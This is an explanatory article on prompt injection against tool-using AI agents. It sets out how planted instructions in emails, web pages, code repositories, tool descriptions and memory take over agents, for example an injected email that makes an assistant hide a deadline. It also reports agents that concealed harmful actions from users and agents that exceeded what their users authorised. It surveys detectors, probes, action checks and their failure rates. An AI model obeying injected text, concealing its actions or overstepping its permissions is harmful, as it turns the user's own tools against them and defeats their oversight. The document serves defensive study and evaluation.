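# Prompt injection against tool-using AI agents and the future need for guard layers

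## What prompt injection is and how it takes over an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in material the model is supposed to work on, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user or developer had given them. If the model can only write text, the result is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent can do more harm because it is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling tools and reading their results. If it can send email, edit files or run commands, it can do these things for an attacker too.

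Developers train their models to resist planted instructions. Many also add guard layers, components outside the main model that inspect its inputs or proposed actions and can flag, strip or block them. The future need for these layers depends first on how the attack works.

### Origins

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the security company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack". The name spread only in September, when the programmer Simon Willison proposed it independently. Willison (2025) later credited the earlier post with coining the term.

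Willison (2022) wrote the September post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, in response to a set of examples by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless programmer builds a database query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types a piece of command language can make the database run it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications in the same way, by joining their own instructions to text from strangers.

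Databases have a good remedy, the parameterised query, in which the programmer supplies the command and the data separately and the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time.

In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could also be a third party. Once an application fetches web pages or reads email, a third party can leave instructions where the model is likely to find them, without needing access to the application. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they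 had built.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The steps are roughly these:

1. The software around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads at a given step. At the start this holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured request to run something outside itself. Here the request is to fetch the page.
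3. Ordinary software carries out the call.
4. The software adds the result, in this case the text of the page, to the end of the context.
5. The model reads the whole context again and produces either another tool call or a final answer. After a tool call the loop goes back to step 3.

An indirect injection enters at step 4. The attacker's words are then in the same context as the user's and can influence every later decision in the task.

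The model cannot simply keep instructions apart from other text, because the context reaches it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text before a model processes it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, describes the input as a list of integers in which any difference between instructions and other text is lost. Putting quotation marks or other delimiters around the untrusted part does not restore the difference. Willison got past such delimiters without altering them, using text that made the original task look finished and then set a new one.

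Developers' software inserts role tags, which mark where the developer's text, the user's text, the model's own reasoning and the tool results each begin. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats these roles as levels of privilege, in which the developer outranks the user and the model should use tool results as information but never follow them as instructions. An outsider normally cannot forge the tags, because the provider's software breaks up typed imitations. But a tag is only one influence on the model's prediction, and nothing forces the model to respect it, whereas a database cannot execute a parameter however it is worded.

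Ye and colleagues measured how much the role tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The probe classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. Writing style therefore had nearly all the effect, and the tags had very little when the two disagreed.

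The same measurement also predicts fairly well whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and had it summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload that file. They varied the wording around the command over 1,000 attempts, for example by adding a plain statement of who was supposedly speaking. The attack success rate rose from 2% where the probe gave its lowest readings for "this is the user's text" to 70% where it gave its highest, a difference within one task that is unlikely to be due to chance. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this evidence comes from models with open weights, and closed models may separate roles better.

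A model can also resist an injection without getting the roles right, because the text resembles attacks from its training. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raise this doubt about defences in general, because it is unclear whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers. A model that has only memorised triggers behaves the same as one that can tell roles apart until someone tries a new kind of attack.

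### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In September 2022, Twitter users did this to a recruitment company's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. They quickly got it to reveal its own instructions and issue threats. Direct injection mostly harms the developer, whose application stops doing its job.

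In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent later fetches, and the victim is typically the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never see the line.

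Jailbreaking means getting a model past its own safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Jailbreaking doesn't require this, since a lone user can do it with a bare model. Usage is not settled, however, and Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks as prompt injection when a user's message imitates a more privileged role.

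The difference matters when choosing a guard layer. A jailbreak filter looks for requests that are harmful in themselves, such as the one about the drug, so it may miss an injected instruction to do something the agent does routinely.

### An injected email, step by step

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the following case in a public contest for breaking agents and describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

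A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model produces a tool call to read the inbox, the mail software runs it, and the messages go into the model's context. One is about a critical contract deadline. Another looks like ordinary marketing, but an attacker wrote it, and it contains an instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

The model now generates its next step from a single sequence of text that contains the user's request, the real messages and the attacker's instruction. If the attack works, the model calls a tool that marks the deadline email as read. The mail software carries out the call because the user has given the assistant permission to mark emails as read. The model then summarizes the other messages. The user reads the summary, concludes that nothing is urgent and misses the deadline.

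This case is awkward for defenders because each part of it is ordinary. The agent used a tool it was allowed to use, on the account it was meant to handle. A detector, which is a guard layer that scores text for signs of injected instructions, would have to flag the marketing email. An action check, which judges the proposed tool call instead, would be given only a request to mark one message as read. The log of tool calls contains the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complex for most users to inspect usefully.

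The contest made the attack easier than it would usually be. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. An outsider writing to a stranger would first have to find out which tools the stranger's assistant has and which message to target.

### Entry points and what the attacker must control

Email requires the least from an attacker, who needs only an address and a message that gets through the spam filter. The filter may itself be a language model that reads the message. Greshake and colleagues call this active delivery because the attacker sends the text directly to the target. They also point out that an assistant that can read and send email could spread the instructions to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

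On the web, the attacker must control some of the text on a page and get the agent to fetch that page. The attacker can own a site and push it up the search rankings, but a comment, product review or advertisement on someone else's site may work just as well. The text can be invisible to people. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions hidden on a page still affected the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser.

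Attackers can similarly plant instructions in code repositories that software-writing agents read. The text could be hidden in source comments, configuration files or the descriptions that accompany proposed changes. Many public projects let anyone propose a change, so the attacker often doesn't need permission to alter the code itself. The attacker could also plant the text in a package that other projects import.

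All of this reaches the agent as tool results, and so do records from business systems, where the attacker may need to control only one field, such as the message attached to an order. Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool does and how to call it, and the software usually loads them before the agent has fetched anything. To plant instructions there, an attacker has to supply the tool or compromise whoever does. That is harder than sending an email, but it has become easier as agents take on tools from more suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources.

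To attack an agent through its stored memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, an attacker usually has to get an instruction in by another route first and have the agent save it. The instruction then returns in later sessions without further effort from the attacker. Memory shared by several applications is riskier, because one compromised application can write instructions that the others will read. A similar problem can occur within a single long task. When an agent runs short of context space, it replaces the earlier context with a summary, and whatever enters that summary comes back as the agent's own notes. Willison describes a 2026 report from OpenAI, which found that some of its models in training had put instructions to themselves into these summaries, with no outside attacker involved.

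Some injection routes are harder to classify. A user may copy text from a web page and paste it into the agent without realizing that it contains an instruction. Images can contain text that the model reads. A short injection may only tell the agent to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which gives a filter little text to examine at the first stage.

How much an attacker gains depends mostly on the agent's tools and much less on how the injection reaches the agent. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. On this view, a developer should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the email assistant, this would include reading the whole inbox and, if the assistant can send email, sending messages in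 the user's name.

### How to measure attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. These two measures can give very different results. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the most robust was Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, but attackers broke the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%.

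The reported success rate also depends on what counts as success. The contest counted an attack only if the agent carried it out and concealed it in its final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, so its reported rate was 8.5%.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular model or defence. Testing only against a fixed list of known attacks can give badly misleading results. Willison's collected posts discuss a 2025 test of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

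Guard layers also flag harmless items by mistake. The share of harmless items that a guard layer flags is its false-alarm rate, and even a low rate produces many false alarms because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and one email in 10,000 carries an injection, it will flag about 100 harmless emails in every 10,000. Even if it never misses an attack, only about one flag in a hundred will point to an actual injection.

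Attackers can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each malicious email independently has a 0.5% chance of taking over the agent, an attacker who sends 200 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

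Real tries are not independent, however, and the contest figures show roughly how much this matters. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or around 324 per scenario if spread evenly. With an equal 0.5% chance each time, the formula predicts that they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 out of 37, but they broke 13. Part of the gap may come from participants concentrating on some scenarios, but it probably also means that some were nearly unbreakable for this model, so that even 200 tries would gain an attacker very little, while others were far weaker than the average suggests.

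Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked once against the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Someone who has found a working text therefore has about an even chance on the next try, rather than one in 200, and can send the same text to thousands of people who use that model. The formula is useful for showing that a small p is little protection, but it is a poor way to predict how many attacks will succeed.

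### Attempts, successes and spending

Forecasts of prompt injection often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ. One is whether attempts will become more common. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that planting an instruction requires little skill or money, and every new agent that reads outside text is another possible target. Attempts could therefore plausibly increase even if hardly any of them work.

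The number of successful attacks also depends on the success rate per attempt. If attempts increase tenfold while that rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the number of successes stays the same. The harm could still rise, since agents with more powerful tools can do more damage each time.

Spending on guard layers is only loosely tied to both of these. A company may buy a detector because a customer or insurer insists on it, even if the company has never seen an attack. Another may face constant attacks and buy nothing, because its model provider includes protection in the price or because it has chosen defence by design, which means structuring the system so that untrusted text can cause little harm even if it goes undetected. A count of planted instructions on the web is evidence about attempts, but forecasting demand also requires evidence about success rates and the cost of alternatives.

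## How guard layers detect and block injected instructions

Detectors and other text filters screen tool results before the software adds them to the context, while action checks examine proposed tool calls before the software runs them. The two methods make different mistakes, so some products combine them.

Much of the evidence on how well guard layers work comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications (banking, an office workspace, the chat service Slack and travel booking) with attackers' tasks hidden in their data. Its attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds.

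### Classifiers that score text

The simplest detector is a text classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores the text of a tool result, and if the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the text from the agent. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained one on 61,089 harmless and 15,666 malicious examples. Public collections contained few attacks in some common formats, such as CSV files, so they had a larger model write more attacks in 17 formats, including emails, log files and web pages. Later papers call their detector PIGuard.

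Classifiers take little time to run. An agent with one may even finish sooner than an agent without one, because the classifier withholds some text and leaves the agent less to read. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.7 seconds per AgentDojo task with the classifier PIGuard and 11.5 seconds with no defence, although some of the difference came from tasks the agent could no longer complete.

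Detectors most often miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples. The training data for recent models and detectors includes plenty of text that openly tells a model to disregard its instructions, but both do worse when the injected text is written to look like a message from the user. Meta's detector PromptGuard reduced the success rate of one such attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 33% to 20%.

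A guard layer can also use a large general-purpose model instead of a specially trained classifier. PromptArmor asks an off-the-shelf model to find and remove injected instructions, and in tests by He and colleagues it beat most of the specially trained classifiers. It still missed a message that presented data theft as a routine onboarding step required for an audit. The wording would look suspicious only to a reader who knew what the user had asked for.

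### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the text of tool results without checking it for injected instructions. The software puts markers around each result, or alters the text in some other visible way, and the developer instructs the model to treat marked text as information only. This adds almost no overhead and withholds nothing from the model. The model that the attacker is trying to mislead still decides whether to follow the injected instructions, so strictly speaking spotlighting isn't a guard layer.

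The protection is correspondingly weak. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested delimiters on three open models against AgentDojo's strongest standard attack. Attack success rates fell from 22–30% to 13–25%. In a similar test with GPT-4o, described in *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the rate rose from 33% to 49%. Both tests used simple delimiters of the kind Willison had already bypassed, and other forms of marking may do better.

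### Passing on only what the task needs

An agent needs only an address to email someone, but a contact lookup may also return a phone number, a description and a comments field, any of which could carry an injection. Yu and colleagues propose a defence that removes the data the agent doesn't need. Before the tool call, the model specifies the data required, its format and limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, a language model extracts only the data that fits and discards the rest, so an instruction to forward the inbox would be discarded where a date was required.

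This doesn't help when the task needs a long passage of free text, such as when the user wants a summary of an email. For these cases, the researchers added a second test, which gives a language model only the text and checks whether the model proposes a tool call. If it does, the software rejects the text or asks the model to cut the part that triggered the call.

With both parts in place, the strongest standard attack succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases. But even with no attack present, the defence reduced the share of tasks completed by an agent running on Qwen3-32B from 84% to 45% or less. The extraction step sometimes dropped or garbled data that the agent needed, and the second test sometimes flagged ordinary content as a trigger.

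The method also has a gap, as its designers point out. If the user asks the agent to pay a doctor and a planted record lists the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the address has the right format and the agent makes the call the user wanted but with the wrong recipient.

### Probes that read the model's activations

While a model processes its context, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe takes one of these lists, h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model has just read an injection:

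p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from labelled examples. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as the main reason to use probes, since a text classifier needs another model to process all the text again.

Probes have scored very well in tests, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that the usual test is too easy. The test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline from seven such measurements, without access to the model. It ranked a random attack above a random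 harmless moment 96% to 98% of the time in applications it had trained on, close to the result for real probes.

In harder comparisons on six open models, the standard probe, at its default threshold of 0.5, flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are the same moments in the same tasks without the injection. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices laid out like an attack. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data and using a simpler training method lowered these rates to 17% and 11%.

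In applications outside its training data, the improved probe raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text without the usual formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same data, distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the improved probe did, but the probe's threshold carried over better to new applications. With a threshold chosen on the old applications, the probe flagged 82% of the attacks in new applications that had fooled the agent, compared with 38% for the word-frequency classifier. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

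A probe trained this way detects that injected text is present, not that the model is about to obey it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared several internal detectors on successful and unsuccessful injections, and its results suggest that a detector's performance depends on what it measures as well as where in the model it reads. If most injections fail, a probe that detects only their presence will raise many alarms about attacks that would not have worked. One option is to respond to an alarm with something less drastic than blocking the text. The system in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) inserts a passage at the start of the model's reasoning.

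### Checking the action

Action checks don't need to recognise every possible wording of an injected instruction. They run when the agent proposes a tool call, and they differ mostly in how they decide whether the call came from the user's request or from something the agent read. For the email assistant that hides a deadline, the check runs after the assistant has read the inbox and proposed to mark the deadline email as read.

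Task Shield checks whether the proposed call serves the user's task. This is hard to judge here because marking messages as read could be a normal part of checking an inbox. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded against Task Shield in 5% to 7% of cases on average, depending on the model, and it wrongly intervened in 10% to 23% of harmless tasks.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked but the tool results still in place, and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent still tries to mark the deadline email as read when the task is masked, the instruction must have come from the inbox. But an injection that takes effect only alongside the user's real request may not show up in the masked run. MELON also tends to stop the task when it finds an attack. On GPT-4o it kept average attack success to about 1%, but the agent finished only 30% of users'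 tasks under attack, compared with 50% when it had no defence.

AttriGuard changes the other input. It keeps the user's task and weakens the tool results, in these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call in the normal way.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they carry the same information with less force. Code-like structures become prose, and "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
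3. The same agent chooses its next step again, with the same record of its past actions but the rewritten results.
4. AttriGuard looks for the original call among the new proposals. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. If the call has disappeared, the software blocks it and reminds the agent of the task.

The underlying quantity is what He and colleagues call the control effect of the tool results on a call c:

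CE(c) = log P(c | original results) − log P(c | rewritten results)

If the assistant marks the email as read with probability 0.9 after reading the original inbox and 0.01 after reading the rewritten one, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5, and the inbox is clearly causing the call. Commercial models usually don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the assistant makes the call again in one rerun.

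Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry also uses reruns, but it cuts out suspicious passages instead of rewriting everything. It first replaces the user's request with a question about whether the retrieved text is meant to direct the agent, and has the model identify the passages that are. It then removes those passages, restores the user's request, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same call. No calls take effect during these reruns. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AgentSentry lets it continue from the cleaned text. In one set of tests, the agent completed 92% of users' tasks under attack when allowed to continue this way, but only 55% when AgentSentry stopped the run at the first alarm.

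No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 standard cases on each of three models, though the true success rate on cases like these could still be as high as about 0.4%. Attacks that unfolded over longer tasks succeeded in 11 of 96 cases. AgentSentry also increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 seconds to 38.

A third approach uses rules instead of reruns. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a set of rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the user confirms them. Software then compares each tool call with lists of allowed and forbidden commands, file locations and network addresses. It blocks any call that matches a forbidden item and sends anything on neither list to the user for approval. An attacker can't get past these lists with persuasive text, but someone has to predict what the task will need.

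He et al. tested several of these defences on the same agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first column of figures shows the average across four fixed attacks. The second shows results on a sample of 61 cases, where a search program revised its attack up to 200 times per case in response to the defence.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Seconds per task |
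|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | not tested | 57.6% | 11.5 |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | not tested | 56.5% | 12.6 |
| PromptGuard | 9.6% | not tested | 40.2% | 10.1 |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 52.5% | 34.8% | 6.7 |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 29.5% | 54.4% | 21.1 |
| MELON | 0.3% | 82.0% | 54.4% | 16.6 |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% | 67.4% | 32.4 |

AttriGuard's designers produced these figures, and it performed worse when competitors Zhang and colleagues tested it on three other models. Fixed attacks succeeded in 2% to 7% of cases, and AttriGuard wrongly intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. AgentSentry's results deserve the same caution until someone else reproduces them.

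None of these checks deals well with false facts. Of the 19 adaptive attacks that worked on the undefended agent, only two got past AgentSentry, and both supplied a wrong recipient as a plausible piece of data. As with the doctor's address, there was no instruction to find, and the user did want a message sent. A related problem arises when the user hands the decision to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that other people can edit. AttriGuard excludes such requests from its scope, since anything an attacker adds to the list is arguably something the user has authorised.

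### Thresholds and over-blocking

A classifier or probe produces a score, so its operator has to choose a threshold for flagging text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Training can improve this trade-off, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

Over-blocking means flagging harmless material because it shares surface features with attacks. To measure it, Li and Liu picked out words, such as "ignore", that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in ordinary requests. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked them by hand. In one, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Four open detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences.

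To correct bias in their trained detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a model write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector. Its average accuracy across harmless text, attacks and sentences containing trigger words then exceeded 83%.

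Some newer guard models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, on the same sentences, IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other models flagged none, but that doesn't show they can detect injections, because a model that never checks for them would also flag none.

Operators also can't learn much about how a guard affects agents from tests on single sentences. PIGuard was built to avoid over-blocking, yet the agent in the table above completed 35% of its harmless tasks with it and 58% without. An agent reads many tool results during a task, and wrongly withholding one can make the task fail. Real tool results are also full of instructions meant for people. Even Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe, at its default threshold and in applications it had trained on, flagged a third of harmless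 requests such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool results. Its detector catches 95% of malicious results and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which would be good compared with the detectors above. The table compares two attack rates.

| | 1 in 100,000 is malicious | 1 in 100 is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious results | 10 | 10,000 |
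| True alarms | 9.5 | 9,500 |
| Missed attacks | 0.5 | 500 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.2% | 66% |

If r is the share of results that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the last row is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

When attacks are rare, f dominates this fraction. Cutting the first column's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would still leave about 500 false alarms for every 9.5 true ones.

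Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on how they are handled. If the software blocks the flagged text, a task that involves 20 tool results would have nearly a 10% chance of losing at least one harmless result, assuming the errors are independent. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first column would take about 83 hours and find nine or ten attacks.

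The same detector is very useful if an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check by another model. At one second per check, about 5,010 alarms take under an hour and a half, while checking all million results would take more than 11 days. Although almost every alarm is false, the detector removes 99.5% of the checking. This reduction depends heavily on the threshold. Also assuming one second per check, Kale and Vishwanath estimate that at the default threshold the standard probe would create 88 hours of checking per million results, and their improved probe 21 hours.

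They assumed that 1% of results were malicious. They write that this is close to an estimate for résumés sent to automated screening and higher than estimates for web pages. A detector that makes sense for a recruiter could therefore be a poor choice for a browsing agent, even if it performs identically on both kinds of text.

### Asking the user

The oldest action check is to ask the user. Before a risky step, the agent shows the proposed tool call and waits for approval. This takes no computing time, and the user knows better than any classifier what they wanted. But an agent that works for hours may ask dozens or hundreds of times, and people stop reading the requests.

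Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is not alarming in itself, because most of the proposed commands are probably safe. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one ordinary prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

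Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check its default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. But carelessness about someone else's files doesn't easily explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts.

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions may work better if the requests are rare and give users something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that confirmation prompts that users click through can create an illusion of oversight.

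### Guard layers in use

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with two guard layers, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One is a probe that scans tool results before the agent reads them. When it finds a likely injection, it adds a warning to the context but still passes the text on, so a false alarm does little damage.

The second layer is an action check. Calls that only read or search files skip it, as do edits inside the user's project. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a language model decides whether the user has authorised the action. It gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that an injection cannot reach the checker, and removes the agent's own explanations so that a compromised agent cannot persuade the checker to approve an action. As a result, the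 checker can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search result or made it up.

This check uses two stages to address the threshold problem. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5%. The model then reconsiders only the flagged calls, reasoning step by step, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Those cases involved overeager agents, not attackers, so they are weak evidence of how many injections the check would miss.

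When the check blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software brings in the user. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended a long task, but that here the agent usually only has to retry once.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Meta's PromptGuard, by contrast, is an open text classifier that a company can download and put in front of any agent. It has no information about the user's request or the agent's permissions, so whoever installs it has to decide what happens when it flags text.

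### Who runs them and what they can see

The developer of a closed model is in the best position to run probes because it has access to the model's activations. It also has the full context of each request and can learn from attacks on many customers. But it doesn't know each customer's rules, and sending a spreadsheet to an outside address may be routine at one company and a serious breach at another.

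Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry offer models from several developers. A platform can screen the text that passes between a customer's software and the model, and it can run probes on open models it hosts. It may also be able to run them on another company's closed model, depending on its arrangement with that company.

An outside vendor usually has the least information to work with. Lakera, for example, sells a closed detector, and such a service can judge only the text or tool calls that customers send it. Sending the whole conversation would allow a better check, but it would also give the vendor private emails and documents. Vendors can work without the model's activations if they get enough of the agent's record. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the log of an agent's steps, so it can work with closed models.

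The company that deploys the agent controls the software around the model, so it can see every tool result and stop any tool call before it takes effect. This makes it the natural party to run action checks such as AttriGuard and AgentSentry. It also sets the agent's permissions and knows which actions are normal in its business. It can run probes only if it hosts an open model itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that deployers also use controls that don't depend on detection, such as running the agent in an isolated environment and giving it access only to what the task requires. A small company may have nobody to set these up, and then it depends on whatever its model developer or platform has switched on by default.

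## Theoretical arguments about whether filtering can ever be complete

Most guard layers that researchers have tested miss some attacks and block some legitimate work. Better engineering may gradually fix this, or there may be a limit that no filter can get past. Several researchers argue that such a limit exists, for quite different reasons.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that the database engine already makes between instructions and data. David C notes that the same distinction underlies fixes for other old attacks, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser. Some ARM processors even tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

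A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. On this view, detectors, special training and marked text all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

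This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. It gives good reason to think that no markup inside the prompt can guarantee that a model will separate instructions from untrusted text, but it is little help in estimating how often a well-trained model will confuse the two. People hear orders and gossip through the same ears and seldom confuse them. The argument also depends on one model both reading the untrusted text and choosing the actions, a design that developers can avoid.

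Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it did not peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think the search for instructions hidden in data is itself a mistake. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden instruction for a detector to find, and the legitimacy of the request depends on whether the department head really approved the refund.

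They borrow a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, called contextual integrity. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Each norm has five parts:

- the sender
- the receiver
- the subject, meaning the person whose information or interests are at stake
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition that permits the flow, such as consent

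A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist who is treating the patient. Sending them to the patient's employer would break the norm, although only the receiver has changed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five parts to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a forbidden action look legitimate by supplying a false value for one part that, if true, would make the action proper. A forged quotation from the user changes the apparent sender, and an invented company policy changes the transmission principle. The attacker can also influence the agent's judgement of what is right, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone replies.

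The defender could forbid the agent to act on any such claim. But department heads do approve refunds, and the stricter rule would block those too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian put this trade-off in a short theorem. Suppose an honest request and a forged one give the agent exactly the same information, even after it has made every check available to it. If it pays with probability p, then p must be the same in both cases, so

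P(pays the forged request) + P(refuses the honest request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more.

The theorem applies only where such a pair of requests exists, and its proof doesn't show that one exists in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in a system that the attacker can't alter, it can tell the two requests apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that attackers will always be able to invent claims that the available checks don't cover. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical judgement that the proof doesn't establish.

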